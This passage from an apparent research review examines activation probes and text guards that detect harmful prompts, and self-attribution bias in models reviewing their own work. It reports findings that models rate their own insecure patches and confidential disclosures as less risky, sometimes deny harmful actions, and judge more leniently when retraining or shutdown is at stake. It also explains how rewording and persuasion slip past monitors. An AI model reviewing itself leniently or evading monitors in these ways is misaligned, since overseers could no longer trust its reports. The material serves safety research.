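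The probes also missed most harmful prompts from new sources. After training on Alpaca and ForbiddenQuestions, they caught at most 7.5% of the prompts in HarmBench and 15.2% of those in AdvBench. The threshold may account for some of the misses, since thresholds often transfer badly between datasets even when probes still rank harmful prompts above harmless ones. Phrasing probably explains much of the rest. The harmless prompts in Alpaca are mostly instructions and the harmful ones in ForbiddenQuestions are mostly questions, so a probe can do well in training by classifying questions as harmful. Such a probe would miss most of HarmBench and AdvBench, where most prompts are phrased as instructions.

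These results reflect the training data more than the activations. Every training prompt with AdvBench's sentence patterns was harmful, so the probe could not learn from the data to ignore those patterns. Wang and colleagues also asked the same models directly whether prompts were harmful, and the models answered correctly at least 96.5% of the time. They conclude that the models can recognise harm but the probes fail to capture this ability. The comparison would be stronger if the models had also classified the harmless rewrites, where the probes failed.

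In *The Entanglement Wall*, Schwarz (2026) ran a related test that does not depend on a threshold. He used language models to generate pairs of requests on the same topic and in a similar form, one asking for harmful help and the other for help with legitimate work, and he reviewed every pair by hand. Difference-of-means probes for five models had an AUROC of at least 0.996 on a broad mix of harmful and harmless prompts, but between 0.70 and 0.86 on the main set of 70 pairs.

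Within a pair, the harmful request still scored higher 83% to 93% of the time. This is compatible with the lower AUROC because some topics score higher overall than others. Suppose the harmful and harmless requests score 5 and 4 on one topic, and 3 and 2 on another. The harmful request scores higher in each pair, but no single threshold separates the harmful requests from the harmless ones. At their original thresholds, Schwarz's probes caught at least 94% of the harmful requests but also flagged 69% to 99% of the harmless ones.

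### Separate signals for harmfulness and refusal

Besides using better training data, a developer might improve a probe by reading activations at a different token position. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compares activations at the last token of the user's instruction with those at the last token before the reply. Harmful instructions that the model accepts and harmless ones that it refuses cluster by harmfulness at the earlier position and by whether the model refuses them at the later one. In Llama 2, the harmfulness and refusal directions have a cosine similarity of about 0.1, so they are nearly perpendicular.

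The researchers also tested whether the two directions have different effects by adding each one to the model's activations. They asked the model whether a harmless instruction could cause harm, and allowed it to answer only "Certainly" or "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction usually left it at "No". However, "No" is also a natural way to begin a refusal, so the refusal direction might make that word more likely regardless of how the model assesses the instruction. In an online discussion of the work, the researchers said that the direction may act shallowly, by directly eliciting refusal words. The experiment shows that the directions have different effects, but it is weaker evidence that the refusal direction leaves the model's judgment of harm unchanged.

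Zhao and colleagues built a monitor called Latent Guard on the earlier position. It stores the mean activation of some harmful prompts and of some harmless prompts at each layer, and scores a new prompt with activation h as follows:

score = average over layers of [cos(h, harmful mean) − cos(h, harmless mean)]

The cosine of two vectors is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular. If the cosines at one layer are 0.62 and 0.58, that layer contributes the difference, 0.04. Latent Guard classifies an input as harmful if the average across layers is positive. At a single layer, the formula is a linear score divided by the length of the activation, so Latent Guard is close to an average of difference-of-means probes.

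According to the researchers' summary, Latent Guard correctly classified 75% of harmful prompts that used persuasion to get past Qwen2's refusals, compared with 17.8% for the text guard Llama Guard 3. Latent Guard also kept working after they fine-tuned models to accept harmful instructions. If the harm signal generally stays high when refusal fails, such a monitor could catch requests that a model wrongly answers. Two later studies used reworded requests to test whether the signal stays high.

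### The same request at three levels of explicitness

Karne varied the wording of 647 harmful requests while keeping their meaning. Each request has an indirect, a direct and a blunt version, which differ in how openly they state the aim. One version is the original from a public benchmark, and a language model wrote the other two. Two language models checked that all three ask for the same thing in the same detail.

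Two human annotators independently reviewed a sample of 100 sets. One judged that the request stayed the same in 97 sets, and the other in all 100. They recognised the indirect version as the least explicit in 88 and 83 sets, but often reversed the direct and blunt versions. The contrast between indirect wording and the rest is therefore more reliable than the one between direct and blunt wording.

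Gemma-4-31B answered 340 of the requests in indirect wording and 12 in blunt wording. Karne trained a linear probe on the same model, using 3,000 prompts from WildGuardMix. The probe reads the last token of the request. The table shows how it performed when its threshold allowed false alarms on 1% of ordinary prompts.

| Wording | Requests answered | AUROC | Recall on refused requests | Recall on answered requests |
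|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect | 340 | 0.91 | 67% | 21% |
| Direct | 71 | 0.98 | 84% | 35% |
| Blunt | 12 | 1.00 | 95% | 58% |

Recall on harmful requests that the model answers is more useful for judging a monitor that screens prompts, because flagging a request that the model would refuse anyway prevents no harm. The usual measure, recall on all harmful requests, combines answered and refused requests. For indirectly worded requests, recall is 43% overall, 67% on the 307 that the model refused and 21% on the 340 that it answered.

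AUROC makes the problem even harder to see. To trigger an alarm at the 1% threshold, a request has to outscore 99% of ordinary prompts. If every harmful request outscored exactly 95% of them, the AUROC would be 0.95, but the monitor would catch no harmful requests. AUROC also doesn't separate requests the model answers from those it refuses, so high scores on refused requests can compensate for low scores on answered ones.

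Latent Guard did no better than the linear probe overall. It caught 66% of the refused indirect requests and 24% of the answered ones. Karne measured the underlying harm signal in standard deviations above the mean for ordinary prompts. The signal averaged 3.1 for refused indirect requests and 1.2 for answered ones, and the 1% threshold was 2.1.

Rewording a single request also changes the harm signal. The model refused 344 requests in blunt wording but answered them in softer wording. Between the blunt and answered versions, the harm signal fell by an average of 3.8 standard deviations and the refusal signal by 5.7. Zhao and colleagues found that some jailbreaks suppress refusal while the harm signal stays high, but softer wording lowers both signals.

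Loosening the threshold to allow false alarms on 10% of ordinary prompts, rather than 1%, cut the linear probe's misses from 270 to 107 of those 344 requests. The probe still caught refused indirect requests 1.4 times as often as answered ones, down from 3.2 times at the 1% threshold.

Karne tested whether monitors give answered requests lower scores because those requests are milder, by dividing the indirect requests into eight categories of harm. Across four text guards, recall was higher on refused requests than on answered ones in every category, by a factor of 1.13 to 1.88. Differences in severity within a category could still contribute to this gap. Severity is a weaker explanation for the fall in the harm signal, which was measured by comparing versions of the same request.

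The fall may not be due to explicitness alone, because framing and length could also contribute. The indirect versions may use a fictional setting or an innocent pretext, and their median length is 46 tokens, compared with 20 for the direct versions and 32 for the blunt ones.

Sensitivity to wording also makes prediction harder outside safety. *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* (2026) studied monitors that predict whether a hint in the prompt changed a model's answer. Every predictor did worse on questions where paraphrasing changed the answer the model gave without the hint.

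### A judgment of the request or a plan to refuse

A harm score could be low on answered requests because these requests look mild to any classifier, or because the score follows the model's own decision to answer. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, describe a score as a mixture of the two:

score = a × judgment + b × plan + noise

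The judgment part of a monitor's score depends on harm-related features of the request, such as its topic and the act it asks for. The plan part rises with the model's probability of refusing. Mishra and colleagues call a monitor faithful if the judgment part dominates its score. They can't calculate a and b directly because the model forms its plan from the same request, which makes the two parts rise and fall together on most prompts.

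Their solution was to compare models that disagree. They tested 15 open models with 38 readers, meaning different ways of computing a score from activations. Half of the readers use the last token of the instruction and half use the last token before the reply. For a pair of models A and B, the researchers select the prompts that one model refuses and the other answers. They then calculate how well A's score predicts A's refusals on these prompts, as an AUROC, do the same for B, and combine the results:

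disagreement statistic = AUROC(A's score, A's refusals) + AUROC(B's score, B's refusals) − 1

Suppose model A refuses prompts 1 and 2 and answers prompts 3 and 4, while model B does the reverse. Both models give the four prompts scores of 0.9, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.2, in that order. A's refused prompts outscore its answered ones in three of the four possible comparisons, so its AUROC is 0.75, and B's is 0.25. The statistic is 0.75 + 0.25 − 1 = 0. Any score that the models share gives zero here, however well it matches one model's refusals. If each model instead gave its own refused prompts the highest scores, the statistic would be 1.

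The probability that the model's reply begins with a typical refusal word is a realistic reference point for a pure plan. This measure reached 0.45 on 1,048 prompts. Latent Guard's score reached 0.04 at the end of the instruction and 0.23 just before the reply. This supports Zhao and colleagues' claim that the two positions carry different information.

Another test, which compares only prompts that equally many other models refuse, leads to the same conclusion. Among harmful prompts, Latent Guard's score at the end of the instruction predicted the model's own refusals with an AUROC of 0.71, which fell to 0.59 when only such prompts were compared. For the score just before the reply, the AUROC fell from 0.90 to 0.76. Much of the gap that Karne found between refused and answered requests could therefore arise without the probe having access to the model's decision. The text guards, which do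 not read the model's activations, also show the gap.

The tests can't detect a plan that all the models share, because it would also cancel out. But they do avoid a weakness in the earlier study by Zhao and colleagues, who obtained some of their accepted harmful instructions by removing the formatting markers that precede the reply, which makes models refuse less. When Mishra and colleagues repeated this, most of the replies became incoherent. For Llama-3-8B, the number of harmful instructions that counted as accepted rose from 39 to 226, but the share the model actually complied with fell from 88% to 10%.

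### Comparison with simple text classifiers

A faithful score is useful only if it also detects harm. Mishra and colleagues tested detection on 2,248 requests with misleading wording. The harmful requests have unusual phrasing, a persuasive justification or a jailbreak wrapper, and the harmless ones have a jailbreak wrapper or a few violent-sounding words. The median model refused 32.1% of the harmful requests and 4.5% of the harmless ones. For each model, they set every monitor's threshold so that the monitor flagged as many harmless requests as the model refused.

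They also trained classifiers that use only the text. One counts the words and word pairs in the prompt, giving less weight to common ones. Others use sentence embeddings, which are vectors that summarise a text's meaning, produced by a small separate model. The table shows medians for monitors trained on the same 2,000 examples per class, with activations from the last token of the instruction. Llama Guard 3 was not trained on these examples.

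| Monitor | Input | AUROC | Harmful requests caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent Guard | Activations | 0.65 | 24.1% |
| Linear probe | Activations | 0.81 | 31.5% |
| Small neural network | Activations | 0.81 | 36.0% |
| Word-count classifier | Text | 0.75 | 23.9% |
| Logistic regression | Sentence embedding | 0.79 | 32.7% |
| Small neural network | Sentence embedding | 0.81 | 34.9% |
| Llama Guard 3 | Text | 0.81 | 39.5% |

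The linear probe ranks the requests better than word counts do, but it has no clear advantage over the same kind of classifier on sentence embeddings. It also catches about as many harmful requests as the model refuses. These differences were not visible on familiar prompts, where all the activation monitors had an AUROC of at least 0.998.

Just before the reply, the results look better. Latent Guard, trained there on only 100 examples per class, caught a median of 43.9% of the harmful requests and beat the model's own refusals in 12 of the 15 models. To see where the gain comes from, let r be the share of harmful requests that the model refuses, a the share of answered harmful requests that the monitor flags, and m the share of refused harmful requests that it misses. Then:

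gain = (1 − r) × a − r × m

The medians are r = 0.32, a = 0.18 and m = 0.06. At these values, the monitor gains 0.68 × 0.18 = 0.122 from answered requests and loses 0.32 × 0.06 = 0.019 on refused ones, for a net gain of about 0.10. The median of the 15 measured gains is 0.074, and the median catch rate exceeds the median refusal rate by 0.118. These three figures can differ because the formula is exact for each model, but the medians may come from different models. For Gemma-3-27B alone (r = 0.321, a = 0.27, m = 0.06), the formula gives 0.164, which matches the measured 0.163 apart from rounding.

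All of the gain comes from requests labelled as answered, and those labels are weak. Mishra and colleagues counted a reply as a refusal only if it contained a phrase from a fixed list. A language model examined 135 replies to harmful requests that this rule counted as answers and found harmful help in only 13. Most of the others were partial or sanitised answers, or refusals worded differently from the list. Much of the apparent gain may therefore come from recognising refusals that the list missed. Karne's labels are better suited to measuring recall on answered requests because they come from a judge that read eight responses to each request.

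More harm labels improved the linear probe at the end of the instruction but weakened the one just before the reply. As the training set grew from 100 to 2,000 examples per class, the latter probe's gain over the model's refusals fell from 0.082 to −0.025, and its disagreement statistic fell from 0.25 to 0.12. This may be because the small training set mainly teaches the probe to separate refused from answered prompts, and the additional harm labels move it away from that distinction. Of the 38 readers, only those with a disagreement statistic of at least 0.25 clearly beat the model's refusals.

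### Persuasive framing and alarming words

Activations have a clear advantage on persuasive requests. Adding a persuasive justification lowered Latent Guard's AUROC by 0.10 to 0.37, depending on the model, but caused no such drop for the linear probe trained on 2,000 examples per class. On these requests, the probe's AUROC was 0.11 higher than that of logistic regression on sentence embeddings, and it was higher in all 15 models. This advantage requires about 2,000 labeled examples per class.

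This finding is hard to reconcile with Latent Guard's 75% on persuasive prompts, where Llama Guard 3 scored 17.8%. Thresholds probably explain much of the difference. Llama Guard 3 ranked persuasive requests better than Latent Guard did, but at its default threshold it flagged only 11% of those whose plain versions it had flagged. When Mishra and colleagues set thresholds on ordinary harmless prompts, the linear probe caught 72% of the persuasive requests that the models answered, much as Zhao and colleagues would expect. But it also flagged 35% of the reworded harmless requests, while the models themselves refused 4.5%.

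The linear probe's other advantage is in handling harmless requests that sound alarming. When the researchers set the threshold on these requests alone, the share of harmful requests the probe caught was 47 percentage points higher than the share the model refused. For a neural network on sentence embeddings, the gain was only 3 points. Both classifiers trained on the same data, which included many harmless requests of this kind, but the embedding classifier did not learn to handle them.

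The linear probe raises fewer false alarms on alarming words but more on jailbreak wrappers. At the threshold that produced the 47-point gain, it flagged 59% of harmless requests in jailbreak wrappers, while the model refused 4%. If the threshold is set on the wrapped requests instead, the share of harmful requests the probe catches is 8 points lower than the share the model refuses.

### Forecasting refusal and checking the model

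Whether it matters that a probe reads the model's plan depends on what the probe is for. The position just before the reply is a good choice for a developer who wants to know early whether the model will refuse. Among harmful prompts, Latent Guard's score at that position predicted refusal with a median AUROC of 0.90, and computing it takes only one pass over the prompt.

The same probe has a serious weakness as a check on the model, because anything that gets the model to answer also lowers the probe's score. The probe is therefore most likely to miss a harmful request when the model wrongly answers it. It can also flag harmless requests that the model wrongly refuses. Gemma-3-12B refused a harmless request for synonyms because the wording included "murder", and the probe also flagged the request based on its score just before the reply.

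A probe that reads the plan can still detect a harmful request when the model comes close to refusing but answers, but not when the model shows no tendency to refuse. Among the 750 harmful requests with persuasive framing, Llama-3-8B answered 366 that Latent Guard missed at both positions and Llama Guard 3 also missed. Qwen3-8B answered 568 such requests. Moving the probe to the end of the instruction makes its output depend less on the model's decision, but the probe can still miss a harmful request that sounds harmless.

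### Training on matched wordings

Karne also tried to remove the sensitivity to wording by fine-tuning the text guard Qwen3Guard on 450 of his requests. He tested it on other requests, including 105 that Gemma answered in indirect wording. The table shows recall on those 105 requests and false-positive rates on two kinds of harmless prompt. The threshold was always set to give a 1% false-positive rate on ordinary prompts.

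| Training data | Recall on answered requests | False alarms, indirect wording | False alarms, alarming words |
|---|---|---|---|
| No additional training | 24% | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| Harmful requests in original wording | 42% | 0.2% | 13.7% |
| Harmful requests in all three wordings | 98% | 16.1% | 11.2% |
| Harmful and harmless requests in all three wordings | 89% | 1.1% | 9.4% |
| The same, plus harmless requests with alarming words and a penalty | 88% | 1.1% | 4.8% |

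When the training examples in the three wordings were all harmful requests, the guard learned to treat indirect phrasing as a sign of harm. Adding harmless requests in the same wordings largely removed this shortcut. The penalty in the last row discourages changes to the guard's original scores on harmless prompts. Together, the penalty and the added harmless requests halved the false alarms on prompts with alarming words, but recall on persuasive requests from other benchmarks fell from 36% to 23%.

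A more obvious remedy, adding safe prompts that resemble harmful ones, failed when Karne tried it. Karne added 1,350 such prompts from OR-Bench to the harmful requests in their original wording, and recall on answered requests fell to 4%. The OR-Bench prompts tend to be indirect, so the guard learned to treat indirect wording as a sign of safety.

Karne did not retrain any probes this way. Probes can adapt less than text guards, because training a probe only selects a direction within the model's activations and leaves the activations themselves unchanged. If d is the average change in the activations from the indirect to the blunt version of a request, the probe needs weights w that make w·d close to zero while still giving harmful and harmless requests different scores. With thousands of coordinates, many directions make w·d close to zero. Separating harmful from harmless requests can still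 fail if the model's activations do not distinguish them when both are worded indirectly.

Schwarz's results give some reason for optimism, because probes trained directly on his matched pairs distinguished harmful from legitimate requests in all three models he tried. However, the pairs control for topic and do not vary how explicit a single request is.

The closest test of the full remedy concerns prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that an AI agent reads. In *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, Kale and Vishwanath (2026) found that position in the conversation and text lengths alone gave an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98 on the standard test. They then added matched examples to a linear probe's training data, some of them conversations without the injection and others with a harmless notice in the attack's formatting.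 They also added attacks without the formatting, so that formatting alone would not reveal the label.

In applications that the probe had trained on, the median false-alarm rate fell from 59% to 17% on matching conversations without an injection and from 95% to 11% on harmless notices in the attack's formatting. The probe still caught 96% of attacks without the formatting, compared with 97% before. The classifier was unchanged, so the improvement came from the training data. In new applications, false alarms also stayed low, but the share of unformatted attacks that the probe caught at its default threshold fell from 89% to 58%. A harm probe trained on matched wordings could likewise miss more cases on topics and phrasings outside its training data.

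## Experiments on how models judge their own output

Training a probe for lenient self-review first requires reliable examples of it. Most evidence of this leniency comes from behavioral experiments, which record models' ratings but not their activations.

### The same action in three formats

Khullar and colleagues ran the most direct of these experiments on ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Each model rated an action in a fresh conversation and in two formats that present the action as the model's own. The same-turn format puts the action and the rating in one response, and the previous-turn format puts the rating one turn after the action.

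The coding tasks came from SWE-bench, a collection of real software issues with tests for checking whether a patch (a proposed code change) works. The researchers chose issues that a weaker model had failed to solve, so that wrong patches would be common. For the security experiments, they planted comments in the code that looked like a maintainer's notes and asked for something unsafe, such as an insecure database query. They kept only patches that followed the planted instruction, so every patch under review contained a vulnerability. In one setting, the reviewing model was five times as likely to approve such a patch when it was attributed to that same model.

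The software tests provide an independent reference for correctness. When GPT-5 rated its own patches in a fresh conversation, its ratings separated passing from failing patches with an AUROC of 0.99. The AUROC fell to 0.92 in the previous-turn format and 0.89 in the same-turn format.

The fall in AUROC means that attribution changes some patches' ratings more than others, since adding the same amount to every rating would leave AUROC unchanged. Suppose two passing patches get 9 and 7 in a fresh conversation and two failing ones get 5 and 2, for an AUROC of 1. If attribution adds one point to each passing patch and four to each failing one, the ratings become 10 and 8 for the passing patches and 9 and 6 for the failing ones, and AUROC drops to 0.75. GPT-5's ratings also rose more for failing patches than for passing ones. Part of the difference may be a ceiling effect, since a patch already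 rated 9 has little room to rise.

Some of the largest changes in ratings came from a simulation in which an assistant handles company email and can forward confidential documents to outsiders. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a disclosure 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a fresh conversation and 0 when the conversation presented the disclosure as the model's own action. Reversals in the opposite direction were five to ten times less common. In some computer-use cases, a model's response denied that it had taken the harmful action or replaced the action with a safer one. The researchers excluded these cases, so the measured shifts cover only responses that treated the harmful action as the model's own.

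The researchers varied how many tokens Claude Sonnet 4 could spend on hidden reasoning before it rated risky code, and found no consistent effect on the bias. The bias weakened in some cases, perhaps because the longer reasoning made the conversation less like the one in which the model wrote the code.

### Tests on other models' outputs

Developers often test a monitor on a fixed set of examples from other sources, which can miss this bias. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches, its AUROC was 0.99 in both self-attributed formats. A developer who saw only this result might consider the formats safe and choose a threshold that fails when a model reviews its own work. In the example with four patches, accepting every patch rated 6 or higher makes no errors on the neutral ratings but accepts both failing patches on the self-attributed ratings.

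Khullar and colleagues also had models rate one another's patches in each format. The bias appeared mainly when the same model had both written and reviewed the patch.

Pasting a patch into an assistant turn produces the same activations as writing it there, so the model can tell whether the patch is its own only from the content. But the content alone does not produce the leniency, because the model rates the same patch more strictly when a user presents it. The strongest bias therefore seems to require both text that the model would write and placement in an assistant turn.

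Results outside coding are less consistent. The researchers wrote 200 computer-use scenarios in advance, half of them involving phishing or scam emails. Attributing the actions to the models clearly shifted their ratings, although the models had not generated the actions. *Language Models Rate Their Own Actions As Safer*, a 2025 workshop version of the study, covered 4,500 samples and found that models forced to click a phishing link rated the click as 20% less risky than when they judged it in isolation. A click looks the same whoever makes it, so a model may be unable to tell that the action came from elsewhere.

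For essays from other sources, the shift was often in the opposite direction, with seven of the ten models giving higher average harm ratings when the conversation presented an essay as their own. The changes ranged from 0.74 points more lenient for Claude 3.5 Haiku to 2.42 points harsher for Gemma 3 27B.

In an online discussion of the study, a reader asked whether models rate their own actions as less suspicious than those of other models. The reader was most interested in the previous-turn format, but noted that the comparison could be made with or without self-attribution. Comparing the ratings directly could mislead, because some models write better patches and some rate more harshly. The reader suggested comparing the average rating that two models give their own work with the average they give each other's. For example, if model A rates its own actions 2 for suspiciousness and B's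 5, while B rates its own 4 and A's 3, the averages are 3 for their own actions and 4 for each other's. Each average includes both reviewers and both writers once, so overall differences in strictness and quality cancel out, and the remaining one-point difference is favoritism.

The researchers replied with their full grid of ratings. In fresh conversations, models rated their own patches about as strictly as other models' patches, and they clearly favored their own only in the self-attributed formats. The reader also noticed that almost every reviewer seemed to rate GPT-5's patches worse than those of the much smaller GPT-5-nano. If so, the neutral ratings may be a poor way to compare quality across models, even though they separated GPT-5's passing and failing patches well.

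The tasks were also short and simple. Khullar and colleagues did not test long agent sessions, and they could study only a few cases in which models took extremely harmful actions without being steered into them. The size of the bias in such cases is therefore unknown.

### Telling a model who wrote the text

Simply telling a model who wrote the insecure patch had little effect on its ratings in this study. In fresh conversations, the researchers told the model that it had written the patch, told it that another model had, or didn't mention the author. Each model's average ratings in the three conditions were typically within 0.5 points of one another on the 10-point scale.

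Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, did find an effect of such statements in ten newer models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. To rule out differences in writing style, they had each model repeatedly choose 20 items from a list of 200 one-sentence story elements, such as events and characters, rather than write text. The models then rated these selections from 1 to 7 for qualities such as originality and coherence.

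For each judge, the researchers paired its own selections with other models' selections that it had scored almost the same when they were unlabeled. They showed the judge each selection twice, labeled once as "your own selection" and once as the work of "another language model". Labeling a selection as the judge's own raised the average score by 0.43 points compared with the other label, whichever model had made the selection. The true source made no significant difference.

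All ten judges scored work higher when it was labeled as their own than when it was labeled as another model's. Compared with their unlabeled ratings, six gave higher scores under the first label and lower scores under the second. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro showed only the increase, and GPT-5.5 showed only the decrease. A gap between the two labels therefore does not establish that a model scores its own work too generously.

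The two studies conflict less than their descriptions suggest. A change of 0.43 on a scale from 1 to 7 is about 7% of the range, and 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 10 is 5%. When Chae and colleagues repeated the experiment with full research proposals, the overall score rose by only 0.2 on a scale from 1 to 10. Scores for novelty and excitement also rose, but the score for feasibility fell by 0.12. Telling a model who wrote a text appears to have a small, measurable effect that depends on the question asked, but placing the text in the assistant's turn can have a much larger effect.

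### Two explanations for self-preference

Much more research concerns self-preference, in which a model judging several answers favors its own, sometimes because that answer is better. The experiments usually hide which model wrote each answer, so a judge that favors its own must be responding to something in the text.

One explanation for self-preference is that the judge recognises its own writing. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, fine-tuned models and found a linear relationship between how well the models recognised their own text and how strongly they preferred it. According to their online summary, GPT-4 without fine-tuning recognised its own summaries much better than two weaker models recognised theirs. All three models were best at telling their own summaries apart from human-written ones, and they also preferred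 their own most strongly over those.

The other explanation is familiarity. A judge may like text that resembles what it would write, without any sign in its activations of who wrote it. The usual measure of familiarity is perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−average log-probability of each token)

A text's perplexity is 2 if a model gives every token a probability of 0.5, and 10 if it gives every token a probability of 0.1. Models tend to assign lower perplexity to their own text, so a preference for low-perplexity text would look like a preference for their own.

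Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, compared models' choices between two answers with human choices. They defined the bias as a difference between two rates of agreement:

bias = P(judge picks its own answer, given that humans prefer it) − P(judge picks the other answer, given that humans prefer the other)

GPT-4 agreed with humans in 94.5% of the pairs where they preferred its answer (1,852 of 1,960), but in only 42.5% of the pairs where they preferred the other answer (118 of 278). The difference between these rates gives a bias of 0.52, the highest of eight models. However, humans preferred GPT-4's answer in 88% of these pairs. Even an impartial judge that relied on common signs of quality might make more errors on the other 12%, so self-preference may not account for all of the 0.52.

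To test the familiarity explanation, the researchers grouped pairs of answers by their difference in perplexity. Most of the open models they tested preferred the answer with lower perplexity, often more strongly than humans did. For all but two, the preference was about equally strong whether or not one of the answers was the judge's own, which supports the explanation for those models. However, the researchers could not obtain perplexities for GPT-4, which had the largest bias.

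### Separating bias from deserved preference

A judge may also pick its own bad answer because it cannot tell which answer is better. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this possibility by replacing the judge's answer with an equally unsuccessful one from another model. Both were worse than the same reference answer:

excess self-preference = P(judge picks its own inferior answer) − P(judge picks another model's inferior answer)

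If a judge picks its own wrong answer 50% of the time and other models' wrong answers 45% of the time, only 5 percentage points can be due to authorship. The table shows this excess, in percentage points, for some of the results.

| Judge | Task | Probability of picking its own inferior answer | Excess over other models' inferior answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Following instructions | 49.8% | −0.2 |
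| Qwen2.5-32B | Following instructions | 22.3% | 11.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Mathematics | 30.6% | −5.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Mathematics | 54.1% | 20.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Multiple-choice questions | 65.4% | 23.3 |
| GPT-4 | News summaries | 49.2% | −17.8 |

Across 37,448 evaluation pairs, only 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeded the control, and about half of the results remained statistically significant. In a repetition of the news-summary experiments by Panickssery and colleagues, GPT-4 picked its own inferior summaries less often than it picked those of other models. This weakens the evidence that GPT-4's original preference was a bias, but it does not explain why fine-tuning a model to recognize its own output changes its self-preference.

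The control also helps resolve a disagreement about model size. *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured bias as the win rate a judge gives its own answers minus the win rate that three other models give them. By this measure, small models were much more biased than large ones, with a score of 41.7 percentage points for Qwen2.5-0.5B and 2.1 for Qwen2.5-14B.

A judge that chooses at random can produce such a pattern. Suppose a small model's answers deserve to win 5% of comparisons with a much stronger model. If the small model picks winners at random, it gives itself a win rate of about 50% and appears to have a bias of 45 percentage points. Using data released by Chen and colleagues, Roytburg and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-0.5B was about as likely to pick other models' inferior answers as its own. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen model picked its own inferior answers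 less often, but more of that preference remained after the control.

In this controlled test, asking judges to reason before deciding reduced bias only inconsistently, and it often made Qwen models more biased. Extra reasoning does not reliably fix self-attribution bias either.

*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared answers of nearly equal quality. Two separate models scored every answer out of 10, and the researchers kept pairs whose average scores differed by at most 0.25. They counted how often a judge picked its own answer in both orders, then subtracted how often it picked a given answer in both orders when neither was its own.

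Of the 20 judges, eight favored themselves, nine favored other models and three showed almost no bias. LongCat-Flash-Chat consistently picked its own answer in 74.1% of pairs, compared with a baseline of 43.4%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 19.3% of pairs, below its baseline of 42.2%, so it was biased against itself. The baseline does not control for every preference, because a judge that rates long answers higher and also writes them will still appear to favor itself. But the range of results suggests that a leniency probe needs labels from the model it will monitor, since examples from another model may reflect the opposite bias.

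### Evidence for recognition and familiarity

Hiding a model's style can reduce its self-preference. When Chen and colleagues had another model rewrite both answers in the same style, Llama-3.1-8B's bias score fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points. Rewriting makes the text both less familiar to the model and harder for it to recognise as its own, so either change could explain the drop.

The story selections of Chae and colleagues provide a different test of whether familiarity drives the ratings. The ten models' choices were distinctive enough that a simple classifier could identify which model had made a selection 50.7% of the time. If familiarity mattered, models should have preferred their own selections even without labels. Seven of the ten did give their own selections higher average scores. After the researchers adjusted for selection quality and judge strictness, and excluded two judges that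 gave almost everything similar scores, the difference was 0.003 points.

Chae and colleagues regard this as evidence against familiarity as an explanation, but they did not measure perplexity, and a list of prewritten sentences may be a weak test of familiarity. The models also did not have to recognise authorship themselves because it was given in the labels, so the label effect shows that authorship can change a rating but does not show that models detect it unaided.

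A monitor could measure how familiar a text is to a model from the probabilities the model gives to its tokens, without a probe. But if models judge their own output leniently because they recognize it as theirs, their activations should also contain an authorship signal, which a probe might be able to read.

### Compliance with requests a model calls harmful

A model can comply with a request that it would call harmful if asked. In *Behind Harmful Compliance*, Kabir and Tiganj (2026) compared versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B that complied with almost every harmful request after being modified in different ways. They asked each version whether harmful requests violated policy, whether a safe assistant should refuse them, and whether the requests sought usable harmful guidance.

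Versions trained by reinforcement learning answered much like the original models, while versions trained to imitate harmful answers had largely lost the ability to make these judgments. Removing a refusal direction from the weights had little effect on the judgments in Llama but weakened them in Qwen. The researchers trained each version with only one random seed, and the amount of training differed between methods, so these results may not hold for the methods in general.

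The questions were about the requests rather than the models' answers to them. Even so, the result makes it harder to infer from a model's behavior whether it recognizes a request as harmful, since two models may give equally harmful answers when only one still does so.

### Verdicts with consequences

Leniency can also arise when a model judges another model's output. In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) had three models label 1,520 fixed responses as safe or unsafe. The system prompt was either neutral or described one of three consequences for the judged model: retraining if it scored low, permanent shutdown if it scored low, or deployment to millions of users if it scored high.

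A 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 showed the largest change in the main safety tests. It labeled 33.1% of a set of subtly harmful responses as unsafe with the neutral prompt, but 23.3% with the deployment prompt, which the researchers had expected to make judges stricter.

The paper reports leniency in 58 of 72 comparisons, but this count includes comparisons with no change. In its full tables, the share of responses labeled unsafe fell in 46 comparisons, stayed the same in 10 and rose in 16, so the count should be 56 even with the unchanged comparisons included. The effect also depends heavily on the dataset, as the share fell in 30 comparisons and rose in 3 on HarmBench, but fell in 16 and rose in 13 on WildGuard. The paper's significance test overstates the certainty because it treats all 72 comparisons as independent, when many share the same responses and neutral verdicts.

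Gupta and colleagues also searched DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning for references to the consequences and found none in 4,560 judgments. They conclude that reading the reasoning would not reveal the bias. The search used keywords, so it could miss indirect references. The keywords also included ordinary words such as "consequence" and "permanently", which might be expected to appear occasionally in discussions of harmful text, so a count of zero raises some doubt about whether the search worked as intended.

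Most of the responses came from other models or existing datasets, so the experiment is mainly evidence about judges in general. It does not show whether judges would be more lenient in self-review, where the consequences would fall on the reviewing model itself. The results are another reason to keep everything except authorship fixed when collecting labels for a leniency probe.

### Low ratings and internal signs of harm

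When Claude Opus 4 rates a disclosure 10 for risk in a fresh conversation but 0 as its own action, the rating of 10 shows that it can recognise the danger. The rating of 0 doesn't show whether its activations still mark the disclosure as harmful. If they do, attributing the disclosure to the model may change only the number it writes, and an ordinary harm probe could reveal that the review was too lenient. But attribution may instead weaken the harm signal itself, in which case the probe's score would fall along with the rating.

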